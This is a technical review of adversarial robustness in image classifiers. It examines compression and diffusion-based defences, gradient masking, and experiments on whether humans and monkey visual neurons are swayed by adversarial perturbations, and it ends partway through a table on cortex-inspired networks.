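The two thresholds can differ greatly for the same classifier. A codec's rounding errors are not aligned with the classifier's gradient, so they must be far larger than an attacker's changes to do the same harm, like the random changes to the linear classifier described earlier. Even if a codec designer finds that a classifier tolerates sizeable errors in every band, an attacker can still defeat it with much smaller ones.

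Compressing efficiently for a classifier also conflicts with defending it. To save bits without losing accuracy, an encoder should use small steps in the bands where the classifier is sensitive and large ones elsewhere. But an attacker gains most from changes in those same sensitive bands, and small steps let them through. DeepN-JPEG's minimum step is 5, which by the 16ε rule is sure to erase only perturbations smaller than a third of a grey level, even with two passes. Raising it to 64 to cover a budget of 4/255 would round the strongest bands nearly 13 times as coarsely, and in DeepN-JPEG's own tests AlexNet started to lose accuracy once the steps in those bands exceeded 5.

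## Does compression closer to human judgment protect classifiers better?

Räber, Plesner and colleagues at ETH Zürich (2025) responded to JPEG's failure by trying codecs that follow human judgment more closely, rather than fitting the codec to the classifier. JPEG models human vision crudely, applying the same table to gravel and sky. In *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, they argue that a better codec should help in two ways. If it keeps what matters to people and drops the rest, it should remove the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described, along with the attacker's changes. And if its output still looks like a photograph, the classifier should handle it better than the blocks and smears of heavy JPEG compression.

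### How learned codecs work

The codecs in question are learned codecs, which replace JPEG's fixed cosine patterns with two neural networks. The encoder turns a picture into a smaller grid of numbers and rounds them. A packing step then gives short codes to the values that the codec expects most often. The decoder turns the grid back into a picture. Designers train the two networks together on photographs by minimising a loss, which Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, write as

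loss = rate + λD − βR

The rate is the estimated number of bits in the file. D is the distortion, the average difference between an original x and its reconstruction x̂:

D = E[Δ(x, x̂)]

where Δ might be the squared error. R is the realism, which measures how closely the reconstructions as a group resemble photographs as a group:

R = −d(p_x̂, p_x)

Here p_x̂ and p_x are the distributions of reconstructions and originals, and d measures how far apart they are. The designer chooses λ and β to set how much each term counts.

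Low distortion and realism are conflicting goals. Suppose a file has room for the shape and colour of a lawn but not for each blade of grass. A decoder trained only on squared error produces a smooth green, because the average of all possible lawns gives the smallest expected error. A decoder trained for realism produces blades in the wrong places, which raises the squared error but looks like a photograph of a lawn. Yochai Blau and Tomer Michaeli proved that this conflict exists for any measures of distortion and realism.

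The codecs Hyperprior and ELIC are trained for low distortion, with no realism term in the loss. HiFiC adds a discriminator, a network that learns to tell reconstructions from real photographs while the decoder learns to fool it. Its training also measures distortion partly in the features of another neural network, according to *Analysis of Neural Image Compression Networks for Machine-to-Machine Communication* (2022). MRIC and CRDR let the user adjust realism after training. In MRIC the setting affects only the decoder, so the same compressed file can produce a smooth lawn or a detailed one.

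*High-Fidelity Generative Image Compression* (2020), which introduced HiFiC, describes a study in which 14 participants preferred HiFiC's pictures to those of BPG, a conventional codec, even when BPG used twice as many bits.

### Results on ten easy categories

In their first experiments, in April 2025, Räber and colleagues compared JPEG at quality 25 with ELIC and HiFiC on Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten categories that are easy to tell apart. The attack was a ten-step version of FGSM. The table shows the accuracy of a vision transformer at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

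| Codec | Bits per pixel | No attack | Attack ignores the codec | Attack passes through the codec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 1% | – |
| JPEG | 0.78 | 100% | 56% | 4% |
| ELIC | 0.14 | 99% | 97% | 20% |
| HiFiC | 0.15 | 100% | 98% | 8% |

The two learned codecs, ELIC and HiFiC, appear to protect the classifier almost perfectly against an attacker who ignores the codec, but most of the protection disappears when the attacker computes gradients through it. With a ResNet-50, the gap between codecs is even smaller. Under the second attack, JPEG keeps 21%, ELIC 29% and HiFiC 20%. *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (2026), a survey, similarly warns that compression defences in general can become less effective when the attacker adapts.

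Human judgment also seems unlikely to explain the learned codecs' lead over JPEG when the attack ignores the codec, because ELIC does about as well as HiFiC, though only HiFiC's training rewarded realism. JPEG may trail simply because it compressed the pictures about five times less, as measured in bits per pixel. Räber and colleagues also tested settings with similar file sizes, and there JPEG does about as well as the learned codecs or better. At 0.42 to 0.48 bits per pixel, against an attack that ignores the codec, JPEG keeps 93%, two versions of HiFiC keep 92% and 87%, and ELIC keeps 68%. Against an attack through the codec, all of them keep between 2% and 6%.

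The main advantage of learned codecs is that they can compress images much further before clean accuracy falls. At quality 5, JPEG still uses 0.35 bits per pixel and clean accuracy drops to 94%, while ELIC keeps it at 99% with 0.14 bits per pixel.

*Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) compares codecs at equal file sizes on face images, using attacks designed without accounting for the codec. JPEG 2000 removed the perturbations best in almost every test, and one of the paper's own learned codecs removed the least. The paper's codecs are designed to keep faces recognisable at tiny file sizes rather than to look good to people, so this is evidence about learned codecs more than about human judgment.

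The April paper also reported that repeated compression helped. With the ResNet-50 and an attack through the codec, one pass of JPEG kept 21% and five passes kept 93%. In August Räber and colleagues attributed this mainly to gradient masking. On ImageNet, 50 passes of JPEG kept 68% when the attacker computed the gradient through all 50, but only 7% when the attacker used the gradient of a single pass. The likely reason is that this attack also used Shin and Song's smoothed rounding, whose slope is close to zero near whole steps. After one pass nearly every coefficient lies near a whole step, so each further pass shrinks the gradient to almost nothing.

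### Realism as an explanation

The August paper drops the general claim about human-aligned compression and attributes the protection to realism specifically. Räber and colleagues moved to full ImageNet, with 1,000 categories, and attacked each codec in several ways. One attack was PGD with the codec's own gradient. Another used the straight-through approximation, which treats the codec as if it changed nothing, and a third used the gradient of a surrogate network trained to imitate the codec. A fourth aimed to make the codec's reconstruction as bad as possible. For codecs with a realism setting, a fifth computed the gradient at a different setting from the defender's. MRIC faced fewer of these attacks than the other codecs.

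The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 at 4/255. Without a codec or an attack, it gets about 80% right.

| Codec | Clean accuracy | Attack ignores the codec | Strongest attack tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 79% | 49% | 1% |
| JPEG | 70% | 66% | 5% |
| ELIC | 60% | 59% | 16% |
| HiFiC | 62% | 60% | 12% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46% | 45% | 16% |
| CRDR, high realism | 62% | 60% | 35% |
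| MRIC, low realism | 53% | 51% | 27% |
| MRIC, high realism | 63% | 59% | 39% |

Turning up the realism setting more than doubled CRDR's accuracy under attack and added 12 points to MRIC's. Accuracy rose steadily as Räber and colleagues increased realism, but it peaked at a moderate level of distortion, since too little left the perturbation in place and too much destroyed the picture. They suggest that realism helps because it keeps the output close to the classifier's training photographs, and because the new detail that the decoder generates may cover up what remains of the perturbation.

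At a budget of 4/255, Hyperprior's accuracy fell to 1% under the strongest attack but stayed at 79%, as if there had been no attack, when the attacker used the codec's own gradient. It was still 78% in a smaller test with 400 steps and a budget of 16/255, which is a warning sign of gradient masking, where a defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker without making the classifier much more robust. Räber and colleagues then replaced the gradient through the codec with random numbers, and accuracy was about the same (77%), so the real gradient had carried almost no useful information. Back at 4/255, an attack that ignored the codec altogether cut accuracy to 49%, the straight-through approximation cut it to 11%, and the surrogate's gradient cut it to 1%, so Hyperprior had provided almost no protection.

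High-realism CRDR does not show this pattern. The codec's own gradient gives one of the strongest attacks on it, and larger budgets do more damage. Räber and colleagues also plotted how the loss changes around attacked images and found the surface about equally jagged at low and high realism. But both surfaces were much more jagged than the bare classifier's, so some masking probably remains. The best ten-step attack on high-realism CRDR at 8/255 used the gradient from a lower realism setting, which is another sign of masking.

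### Testing the realism claim

Part of the gap between low and high realism exists before any attack. CRDR's clean accuracy is 46% at low realism and 62% at high realism, so it has fewer correct answers to lose at low realism. Dividing by clean accuracy roughly corrects for this. Under the strongest attack, CRDR keeps 35% of its correct answers at low realism and 56% at high realism, while MRIC keeps 51% and 62%. The advantage of high realism shrinks, especially for MRIC, but remains. Even this correction may be too small, because blurred images probably lower a classifier's confidence in its correct answers, which makes them easier for an attacker to overturn.

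MRIC's realism setting affects only the decoder, so for any given attacked picture, the compressed file is the same at both settings and the encoder has discarded the same part of the perturbation. Any benefit from realism must therefore arise in the decoder, and it may consist largely of repairing the damage that compression does to the picture.

Most of the attacks also ran for only ten steps. In a test on 5,000 images at 4/255, Räber and colleagues let PGD run longer:

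| Attack steps | CRDR, low realism | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 36% |
| 50 | 9% | 23% |
| 100 | 8% | 21% |
| 400 | 8% | 19% |

Nearly half of the apparent robustness at high realism came from stopping the attack early. The results level off after about 100 steps, and high realism still keeps more than twice as much robustness as low realism, so the difference is real. But 19% is a weak defence, and a stronger attack might lower it further, since these long attacks used the codec's own gradient rather than the lower realism setting that had worked better at 8/255.

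Comparisons between different codecs give mixed support to the realism hypothesis. ELIC, HiFiC and high-realism CRDR all have a clean accuracy of 60% to 62%, which makes their results under attack easier to compare. High-realism CRDR does far better under attack than ELIC, as the hypothesis predicts, but HiFiC does worse than ELIC, even though HiFiC was trained for realism and ELIC was not. Räber and colleagues instead compare HiFiC with Hyperprior, and this comparison favours realism (12% against 1% under attack). However, Hyperprior's clean accuracy is almost as high as with no codec, which suggests that it compressed the images much less, and lighter compression also lets more of the perturbation through.

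The theory also has a gap, because realism compares two whole distributions and ignores which reconstruction belongs to which original. A codec that returned a random real photograph for every input could have perfect realism and still be useless. Only the distortion term requires the output to resemble the input. Training also measures realism on ordinary photographs, while an attacker looks for an unusual input on which the codec behaves badly. The decoder can then turn an attacked picture of a dog into a natural-looking picture with the wrong details for a dog. Räber and colleagues saw something like this in their examples. Perturbations against CRDR mostly followed the edges of objects, but at high realism the attack could also alter the texture the decoder invented, and the results still looked realistic.

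Räber and colleagues put CRDR in front of eleven adversarially trained classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, and it made every one worse. If the codec removed perturbations, it should have helped these classifiers too. Under attack at 4/255, their accuracy was between 58% and 71% without the codec and 4 to 6 points lower with it, while their clean accuracy fell by only 1 to 3 points. Räber and colleagues suggest that compression may discard features these classifiers rely on, or that adversarial training may have fitted them too closely to uncompressed pictures with PGD noise.

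Another possible reason is that compression can leave a picture closer to the point where the classifier changes its answer, as Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) report in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*. This would explain why accuracy fell further under attack than on clean images, but they studied attackers who alter the picture after compression, so their result fits this case only loosely.

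### Cleaning images with diffusion models

Diffusion models can produce more realistic pictures than any of these codecs. They generate an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. To clean an attacked picture x, the defender first adds noise:

x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise

where a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the picture remains. The model then removes the noise step by step. The hope is that the noise drowns the perturbation and that the model fills in natural detail in its place, much as a realistic decoder does. Weili Nie and colleagues introduced this method in 2022 under the name DiffPure.

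Räber and colleagues compared CRDR with two diffusion defences on ImageNet at 4/255, taking the diffusion results from earlier work. The diffusion defences kept 39% and 42% accuracy, and CRDR kept 36%. One diffusion defence took over an hour to clean 100 images, compared with 1.5 seconds for CRDR. Its slowness also makes it hard to attack. Räber and colleagues ran a 100-step attack at 8/255 on a shortened version, using only 64 images, and estimated that about 20% accuracy remained. High-realism CRDR kept 9% under a 100-step attack at 8/255.

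DiffPure's published robust accuracy has fallen since 2022. Its designers reported about 71% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but they approximated the gradient because computing it exactly through so many denoising steps takes a lot of memory. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned the attacks then in use. *DiffAttack* (2023) and *ADBM* (2024) each used stronger attacks and lowered the figure to about 46%.

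Much of the remaining protection came from randomness. The model draws fresh noise on every run, so it cleans the same picture differently each time. Attackers usually respond by averaging the gradient over many runs. Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that this helps less than researchers had assumed. The averaged attack had a correlation of only 0.17 with the best attack on any particular run. When they used the same random numbers for the attack and the test, accuracy fell from 72% to 24% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and from 64% to 30% on ImageNet at 4/255. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) similarly concludes that these defences mostly evade the attack through randomness and do little to remove the perturbation.

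A real attacker cannot know the defender's random numbers in advance, so fixing them is a harsh test. But an attacker can often resubmit the same picture until one run fails, and Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) say in *DiffHammer* that single-run tests understate this risk. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) corrected errors in earlier gradient code and accounted for repeated attempts by counting an attack as successful if any of several cleaned copies fooled the classifier. By that standard, DiffPure kept 17% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 12% or 21% on ImageNet at 4/255, depending on the classifier. Taking a vote across the classifier's outputs for the copies raised these figures to 39%, 30% and 33%.

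Kassis and colleagues also explain why making images realistic does not, in principle, prevent an attack. The denoiser is a neural network whose output depends on its input, so an attacker with an accurate gradient can alter the input to make the denoiser produce images that the classifier gets wrong.

### Shrinking the perturbation

Yuezhang and Wei put the realism idea to a direct test, though on diffusion models and not on codecs. They measured how far cleaned images were from natural ones with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a common stand-in for realism that compares the statistics of features from a neural network. Lower values mean greater realism. They also measured how much the cleaning step f, with its random numbers fixed, shrinks a small change η to a picture x:

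compression rate = ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖ / ‖η‖

A compression rate of 0.2 means that two slightly different pictures end up five times closer together; it has nothing to do with file size. The table compares three ways of running the same kind of model for 150 steps on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255. DDPM is the standard procedure, DDIM removes noise without adding fresh randomness along the way, and the third version skips the initial noise.

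| Procedure | FID | Compression rate | Robust accuracy, randomness fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 0.139 | 0.201 | 35% |
| DDIM | 0.148 | 0.241 | 16% |
| No initial noise | 0.201 | 0.177 | 43% |

The procedure with the least realistic output has the highest robust accuracy. By contrast, the three procedures can be ranked correctly by robust accuracy from their compression rates, and this also held at other numbers of steps. Yuezhang and Wei could predict robust accuracy fairly well from the compression rate and the size of change needed to fool the classifier on its own. For the three procedures at 100 steps, they predicted 26%, 11% and 41%, and measured 24%, 11% and 35%.

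Diffusion models also do not restore the original picture. On CIFAR-10, cleaning attacked images with DDPM left them more than three times as far from their originals, measured by Euclidean distance, as the attack had. Any protection comes from bringing the attacked and unattacked versions of a picture close to each other, even if both end up far from the original.

JPEG's rounding often enlarges perturbations. Where coefficients vary widely, a rounding step of 16 erases three in four changes of size 4 and turns the fourth into a change of 16. The typical (root-mean-square) change is then √(16²/4) = 8, twice the original, so the compression rate is 2. The rate falls towards zero only where coefficients reliably round to the same value, as most high-frequency ones do in smooth areas. Räber and colleagues did not measure this rate for CRDR or MRIC. Measuring it at low and high realism would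 show whether the realistic decoder shrinks perturbations or just produces an image that is easier to classify.

A cleaning method can shrink changes to an image only so far, because it must keep the differences between natural pictures. Yuezhang and Wei's analysis suggests that diffusion models strongly shrink changes that lead away from natural images but largely preserve changes that lead from one natural image towards another. An attacker can also look for changes that the added noise does not mask. Kassis and colleagues did this with smooth, low-frequency perturbations, which spread each alteration over neighbouring pixels. They limited LPIPS, a neural network's estimate of how different two pictures look, rather than the size of each pixel change, so individual pixels could change more than in the other tests. On ImageNet, DiffPure's accuracy fell to 0% with all three classifiers they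 tried, even when predictions were decided by a vote across several cleaned copies.

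## Are people immune to the changes that fool classifiers?

A codec modelled on human judgment appeals to designers partly because people seem to resist adversarial perturbations. The evidence for this is often informal. A researcher computes a perturbation on a classifier, looks at the altered picture and still sees a cat. But the researcher designed that perturbation to fool the classifier, not a person.

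### Attacking without a gradient

Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system, so an attacker would have to estimate it from the person's answers, for example by changing one pixel value at a time. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, this takes 150,528 trials. At two seconds per trial, one gradient would take three and a half days without a break, and PGD needs several. People also answer with a category rather than a probability, so changing one value by a few grey levels would almost never alter the answer. More efficient methods need fewer trials, but people still tire, get distracted and answer the same question differently on different occasions.

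A perturbation computed from a ResNet-50's gradient is tailored to that network, so a person who ignores it has passed an easier test than the one the ResNet-50 failed. The usual demonstration therefore can't rule out hidden weaknesses in people, though it doesn't show that they exist. Experimenters have tried to learn more by computing perturbations that transfer better to people and by using tasks that detect small effects.

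### Brief glimpses

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether perturbations made to fool networks also fool people who see a picture only briefly. They computed each perturbation against ten networks at once, because a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They also put a layer in front of the networks that blurs the outer parts of the picture, as the eye does. They then showed the pictures to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten flashes of noise. The viewers chose between two categories (cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage). The perturbations could change each pixel by up to 32 grey levels out of 255, which is eight times the common limit of 4 and large enough for people to notice.

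Any strong pattern makes a picture harder to recognise, so Elsayed and colleagues also tested the same perturbations upside down. A flipped perturbation has the same strength and texture but no longer lines up with the picture, and it hardly affected the networks. People made more mistakes with the upright version in all three groups, although the difference was only borderline significant for spiders and snakes. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues describe an experiment with the same design and group sizes, and estimate the increase in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points.

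In another test, viewers had to choose between two wrong answers, such as cat and dog for an image of an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". People picked the targeted category more often than chance in all three groups. Poor picture quality cannot explain this, because it would not favour one wrong answer over the other. The bias was clear in quick answers but not statistically significant in the slowest third.

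Elsayed and colleagues judged that their perturbations generally don't change what people see when they have unlimited time. Veerabadran and colleagues later tested 50 people with no time limit and still found a small difference on cats and dogs, with error rates of 13.5% for upright perturbations and 8.9% for flipped ones. They note that some of this difference may arise because the perturbation covers details that distinguish the two animals, which a flipped copy would often miss. That is a serious possibility when the perturbation is as large as 32 grey levels.

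### Guessing the machine's answer

People may also be able to recognise what misled a classifier without being misled themselves. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told people that a machine had given some pictures surprising labels and asked them to guess the labels. Many of the pictures were abstract patterns that a network had confidently labelled as objects, such as a golden blob labelled "bagel". Others were altered digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer-generated objects with misleading textures.

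Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many people agreed with the machine more often than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used the same data to calculate how often people agreed with the machine on average.

| Pictures | Number of choices | People above chance | Average agreement | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
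| Abstract patterns, machine's label or a random one | 2 | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, machine's first or second choice | 2 | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, all labels | 48 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Coloured static | 8 | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 9 | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a patch of noise | 2 | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Objects with misleading textures | 2 | 83% | 60% | 50% |

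The two measures differ most in the test with 48 labels. Random guessing matches the machine on one picture out of 48 on average, so two matches were enough to count as agreement. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45% of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing with the machine by this method. None of the 335 people in two versions of this test matched it on half of the pictures or more.

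Dujmović and colleagues also showed that people's agreement with the network depends heavily on the wrong answers on offer. They showed people ten of the abstract patterns, each with four labels. When the three alternatives to the network's label were random, people chose it 49.8% of the time. When the alternatives shared some obvious feature with the picture, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance. For a picture containing a glowing orange curve, which the network labelled a volcano, these alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. People seem to use colour and rough shape to rule out unsuitable labels, whereas the network was over 99% confident with 1,000 labels to choose from.

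Zhou and Firestone compare the effect to seeing a dog in a cloud. People can see that the cloud looks like a dog without taking it for one, but a classifier has no way to express that difference. They also doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the well-known picture of a panda that a classifier labels "gibbon" after a faint perturbation. Their experiments show that people can see and partly make sense of some of what misleads classifiers, but reveal little about faint perturbations to photographs.

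### Small changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues tested much smaller perturbations, which changed each pixel by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 grey levels. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like a given category. Both versions had the same visible content, so people could not use that content to choose between them. Each of the three main experiments had nearly 400 participants.

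In one experiment, people compared two pictures of, for example, a cat, one perturbed to look more cat-like to the networks and the other less. They chose the "more cat-like" version 3 to 5 percentage points more often than the 50% expected by chance, but they might simply have preferred the sharper picture. In the next experiment, the photograph showed something else, and one version had a perturbation towards "cat" while the other had the mirror image of that perturbation. The bias was 5 to 7 points, but the mirrored perturbation was less noticeable.

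The last of the three addresses both objections. People might, for example, see two versions of an omelette picture, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Some questions asked which version looked more like a cat, and others asked which version in the same pair looked more like a truck. Someone who always preferred the sharper or more distorted picture would give the same answer to both questions. People's answers shifted with the question, again by 5 to 7 points on average.

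Even the smallest budget, 2 grey levels, had a measurable effect. In this last experiment, people chose the expected picture 52% of the time, while a network not used to compute the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. Suppose that the perturbation decides the answer on some trials and that the observer guesses on the rest. The perturbation then decides 4% of people's answers and 71% of the network's. It takes about 2,400 independent answers to measure a rate near 50% to within two percentage points, so nobody could detect this bias from one person's answers to a few dozen pictures.

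The task also leaves out the answer people would normally give, "an omelette". People made few errors when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify one altered picture at a time, even with alterations of 16 grey levels. Google DeepMind (2024), where some of the researchers worked, notes that people still see the original category clearly while the machine no longer identifies it. The alterations do bias people's choices, but they don't reliably make people misclassify the picture.

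### Neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys

A person's answer results from many stages of processing, so it may not reveal a weakness in an early stage. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) therefore tested the brain's vulnerability more directly, by recording from a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. Each recording site picks up several neighbouring neurons, so the results are not strictly about single cells.

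The researchers had no gradient for the brain, so they fitted an adversarially trained network to predict how strongly 21 sites in the monkey's brain would respond to a picture, and used the network's gradient to compute perturbations for each site. They showed the altered pictures to the monkey, used the new recordings to improve the network, and repeated this over six days. For the smallest perturbations, the effect on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second and the sixth day.

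Guo and colleagues compared the sites with units in artificial networks by taking the largest change in response that a perturbation caused and dividing it by the normal variation in response from picture to picture. By this measure, the sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The true gap between the sites and the adversarially trained networks could be larger, because the attack on the monkey used an imperfect model, while the attack on the networks used their exact gradients.

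Small perturbations could also make a site respond strongly to a category it normally responded to weakly. One site responded least to dogs, but after a change of Euclidean size 2.5 it responded to dog pictures as strongly as to the category that normally produced its strongest response. Across 17 sites the average size needed was 4.0, which corresponds to a typical change of under 3 grey levels per pixel value. In a separate test, 50 people tried to tell whether two pictures shown in quick succession were identical. With perturbations of size 1 they were right 51% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Perturbations of this size had still changed the monkey's neural responses.

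In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) extended this to three monkeys and to groups of usually about ten sites. They used nearly imperceptible changes to pictures to raise the activity of one site, or a chosen combination of sites, while disturbing the others as little as possible. The intended change was typically about two and a half times as large as the unintended one, but smaller than their model had predicted. Using the model, they found no single perturbation that would work on every picture, so they had to compute a new one for each. The method still worked when they showed a rapid series of different crops from one scene to imitate how the eyes jump around.

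Neither experiment shows that the monkeys saw the wrong object. Guo and colleagues suggest that such sensitive neurons coexist with seemingly robust vision either because recognition is less robust than people assume or because the brain corrects the errors by combining many neurons. The 2025 results fit the second explanation at least as well as the first. If a perturbation can change one site and leave its neighbours nearly unaffected, the output of a later stage that pools thousands of sites might barely change.

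### Perturbations that change what people report

*Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (2020) had earlier used a similar substitute model, of face-selective neurons in monkeys, to design image changes and test them on people. The changes altered people's answers more than half the time when they turned noise into a human face, a monkey face into a human one, or a human face into a monkey one. But the method beat simple blending with another picture only in the hardest case, turning a human face into a monkey one, and Guo and colleagues note that all the changes were clearly visible.

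Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, obtained a much larger effect by taking gradients from adversarially trained networks. They showed people each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no noise afterwards, and then asked them to choose from nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab, that always included the original. Perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no effect on people. With perturbations of the same size from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, people chose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. When the perturbation was aimed at a particular wrong category, people chose that category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

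These perturbations had a Euclidean size of up to 30. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, dividing the Euclidean size by 388 and multiplying by 255 gives the typical (root-mean-square) change in grey levels:

| Euclidean size | Typical change in grey levels | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | Changes that people could not detect in Guo and colleagues' test |
| 4 | 2.6 | Average size that overturned the preference of a monkey site |
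| 6.1 | 4 | The common budget of 4/255, if every value changes by the full amount |
| 30 | 20 | Largest perturbations in the main results with nine categories |
| 48.7 | 32 | Elsayed and colleagues' budget, if every value changes by the full amount |
| 130 | 85 | Typical difference between two unrelated ImageNet photographs |

A limit on the Euclidean size of a change also lets the attacker concentrate it in part of the picture. If three quarters of the picture stays the same, a limit of 30 allows changes of about 39 grey levels in the rest, which is enough to draw the ears and eyes of another animal. A year earlier, Guo and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, had written that fooling people is trivial with a limit above 20, because an attacker can paste in another object.

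The later results are less trivial than this suggests, because blending the picture with a real photograph of the target category had no effect at these sizes. The changes computed from the networks' gradients were therefore unusually efficient. Gaziv and colleagues also estimate that the chosen category first reached 10% of answers at a size of about 9, though an effect this small is again only a bias. At the larger sizes, a person who answers "cat" may be correctly reporting cat-like features that the attacker has added to a picture of a dog. The experiment shows that modest changes can redirect human categorisation, but not whether people are making a mistake.

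The networks were not a perfect guide either, since people needed a perturbation about twice as large as a second adversarially trained network did to be equally disrupted. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) add in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that such transfer can arise from partial similarity, without shared category boundaries.

### Shared details, forced choices or hidden weaknesses

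Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same subtle statistical patterns in natural images. A convolutional network and a transformer, which have very different architectures, both produced perturbations that biased people in the predicted direction, so the effect doesn't depend on a particular design. When people compared the two, they tended to find the transformer's perturbations more convincing, and these contained more edge-like structure. If photographs do contain non-robust features of the kind Ilyas and colleagues described, it would not be surprising for people to pick up a few of them.

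The overlap seems small, though. The strength of a network's response to a picture correlated only weakly with the size of the human bias (coefficients between 0.13 and 0.29). People may also detect a pattern and still not use it to decide what an object is. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises this possibility about features that people might learn to recognise. Zhou and Firestone suggest that the eye's limited resolution and contrast sensitivity hide many perturbations before recognition begins. Dujmović and colleagues reply that this cannot be the main difference, because changes of colour or pose that people can easily see also mislead classifiers.

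The experiments may instead measure a bias in forced choices, with people still recognising the images as usual. Psychologists use forced choices because they reveal information too weak to affect what a person would say freely. Some patients with damage to the visual cortex cannot say which way a line is tilted, yet choose correctly when they have to pick between two answers. This interpretation fits Veerabadran and colleagues' results well. It is also compatible with people and classifiers being sensitive to the same patterns, since those patterns may bias people's choices while being too weak to change what they see. It fits the 2023 experiment with nine categories less well, because people there chose a wrong category when the correct one was available, but the changes to the images were also much larger.

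Whether people have hidden weaknesses is harder to test. The measured effects have grown as the substitute models have improved, both in the monkey recordings over six days and in people when adversarially trained networks replaced ordinary ones. Existing results therefore set a lower limit on human sensitivity. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people may resist perturbations when they look for longer because feedback connections in the brain correct the first impression, or that they may remain just as vulnerable, but to perturbations that researchers cannot find using networks without such connections.

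But a lower limit can also be close to the true value, and the choice of substitute matters. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) finds that, among models that predict people's brain scans, only those built on adversarially trained networks respond to targeted perturbations in a brain-like way. *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models* (McNeal, Deb and Murty, 2025) also finds that such models can behave differently from one another under small perturbations. An attack might even have to suit the individual, since *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) uses pictures near networks' category boundaries to bring out, and then steer, differences between people's judgments.

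None of these later studies repeats the test with 2 grey levels and unlimited viewing, and none of the experiments on people produced a perturbation within 4/255 that makes most viewers name the wrong object when they have time to look. Guo and colleagues propose to search for one with the method they used on monkey neurons. They would show people altered pictures, use the answers to improve the substitute model, compute new perturbations and repeat. If the effect kept growing while the perturbations stayed within the same small limit, people would be less robust than they seem. If it levelled off near the present few percentage points even as the model got better at predicting people's answers, that would be much stronger evidence of robustness than a researcher's impression of the picture.

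## Would a classifier that sees more like a person be robust?

People seem to resist small perturbations far better than classifiers do, so a classifier might become robust if it saw more like a person. Many researchers also suspect the converse, that a classifier made robust by another route, usually adversarial training, will come to see more like a person. Either claim could be true without the other, because a network might copy parts of human vision that have nothing to do with resisting attacks, or resist small perturbations in a way that no animal does.

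Much of the evidence is correlational. Across a set of networks, the more robust ones also tend to resemble human or monkey vision more closely. This correlation could arise because human-like vision makes networks robust, because robustness makes their vision more human-like, or because some third property causes both. Experiments that change one property and measure the other are more informative.

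### A front end modelled on the visual cortex

Dapello, Marques and colleagues, in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020), first measured how well 30 networks could predict the responses of 102 neurons in the macaque primary visual cortex (V1) to textures and noise. V1 is the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Networks that predicted the neurons' responses better also kept more accuracy under weak PGD attacks, with a correlation of 0.85, or 0.73 without the three adversarially trained networks. The weakest attacks had a budget of a quarter of a grey level, less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can store.

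They then built networks called VOneNets, which replace the first layers of an ordinary classifier with a fixed model of V1. Only the later layers learn from photographs. The model has 512 filters, each of which compares a patch of the image with a short grating of light and dark bars that fades out at the edges. The sizes, orientations and spatial frequencies of these gratings follow measurements of real neurons. Half of the filters imitate simple cells, which respond only when the bars fall in the right places, and half imitate complex cells, which respond wherever in the patch the bars fall. The model also adds random noise that grows with the strength of the response, because a real neuron responds differently each time the animal sees the same picture.

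The table compares three versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The last column is an average over PGD attacks with budgets of up to one grey level and attacks with similarly small limits on two other measures of size.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Noise, blur, weather and similar | White-box attacks |
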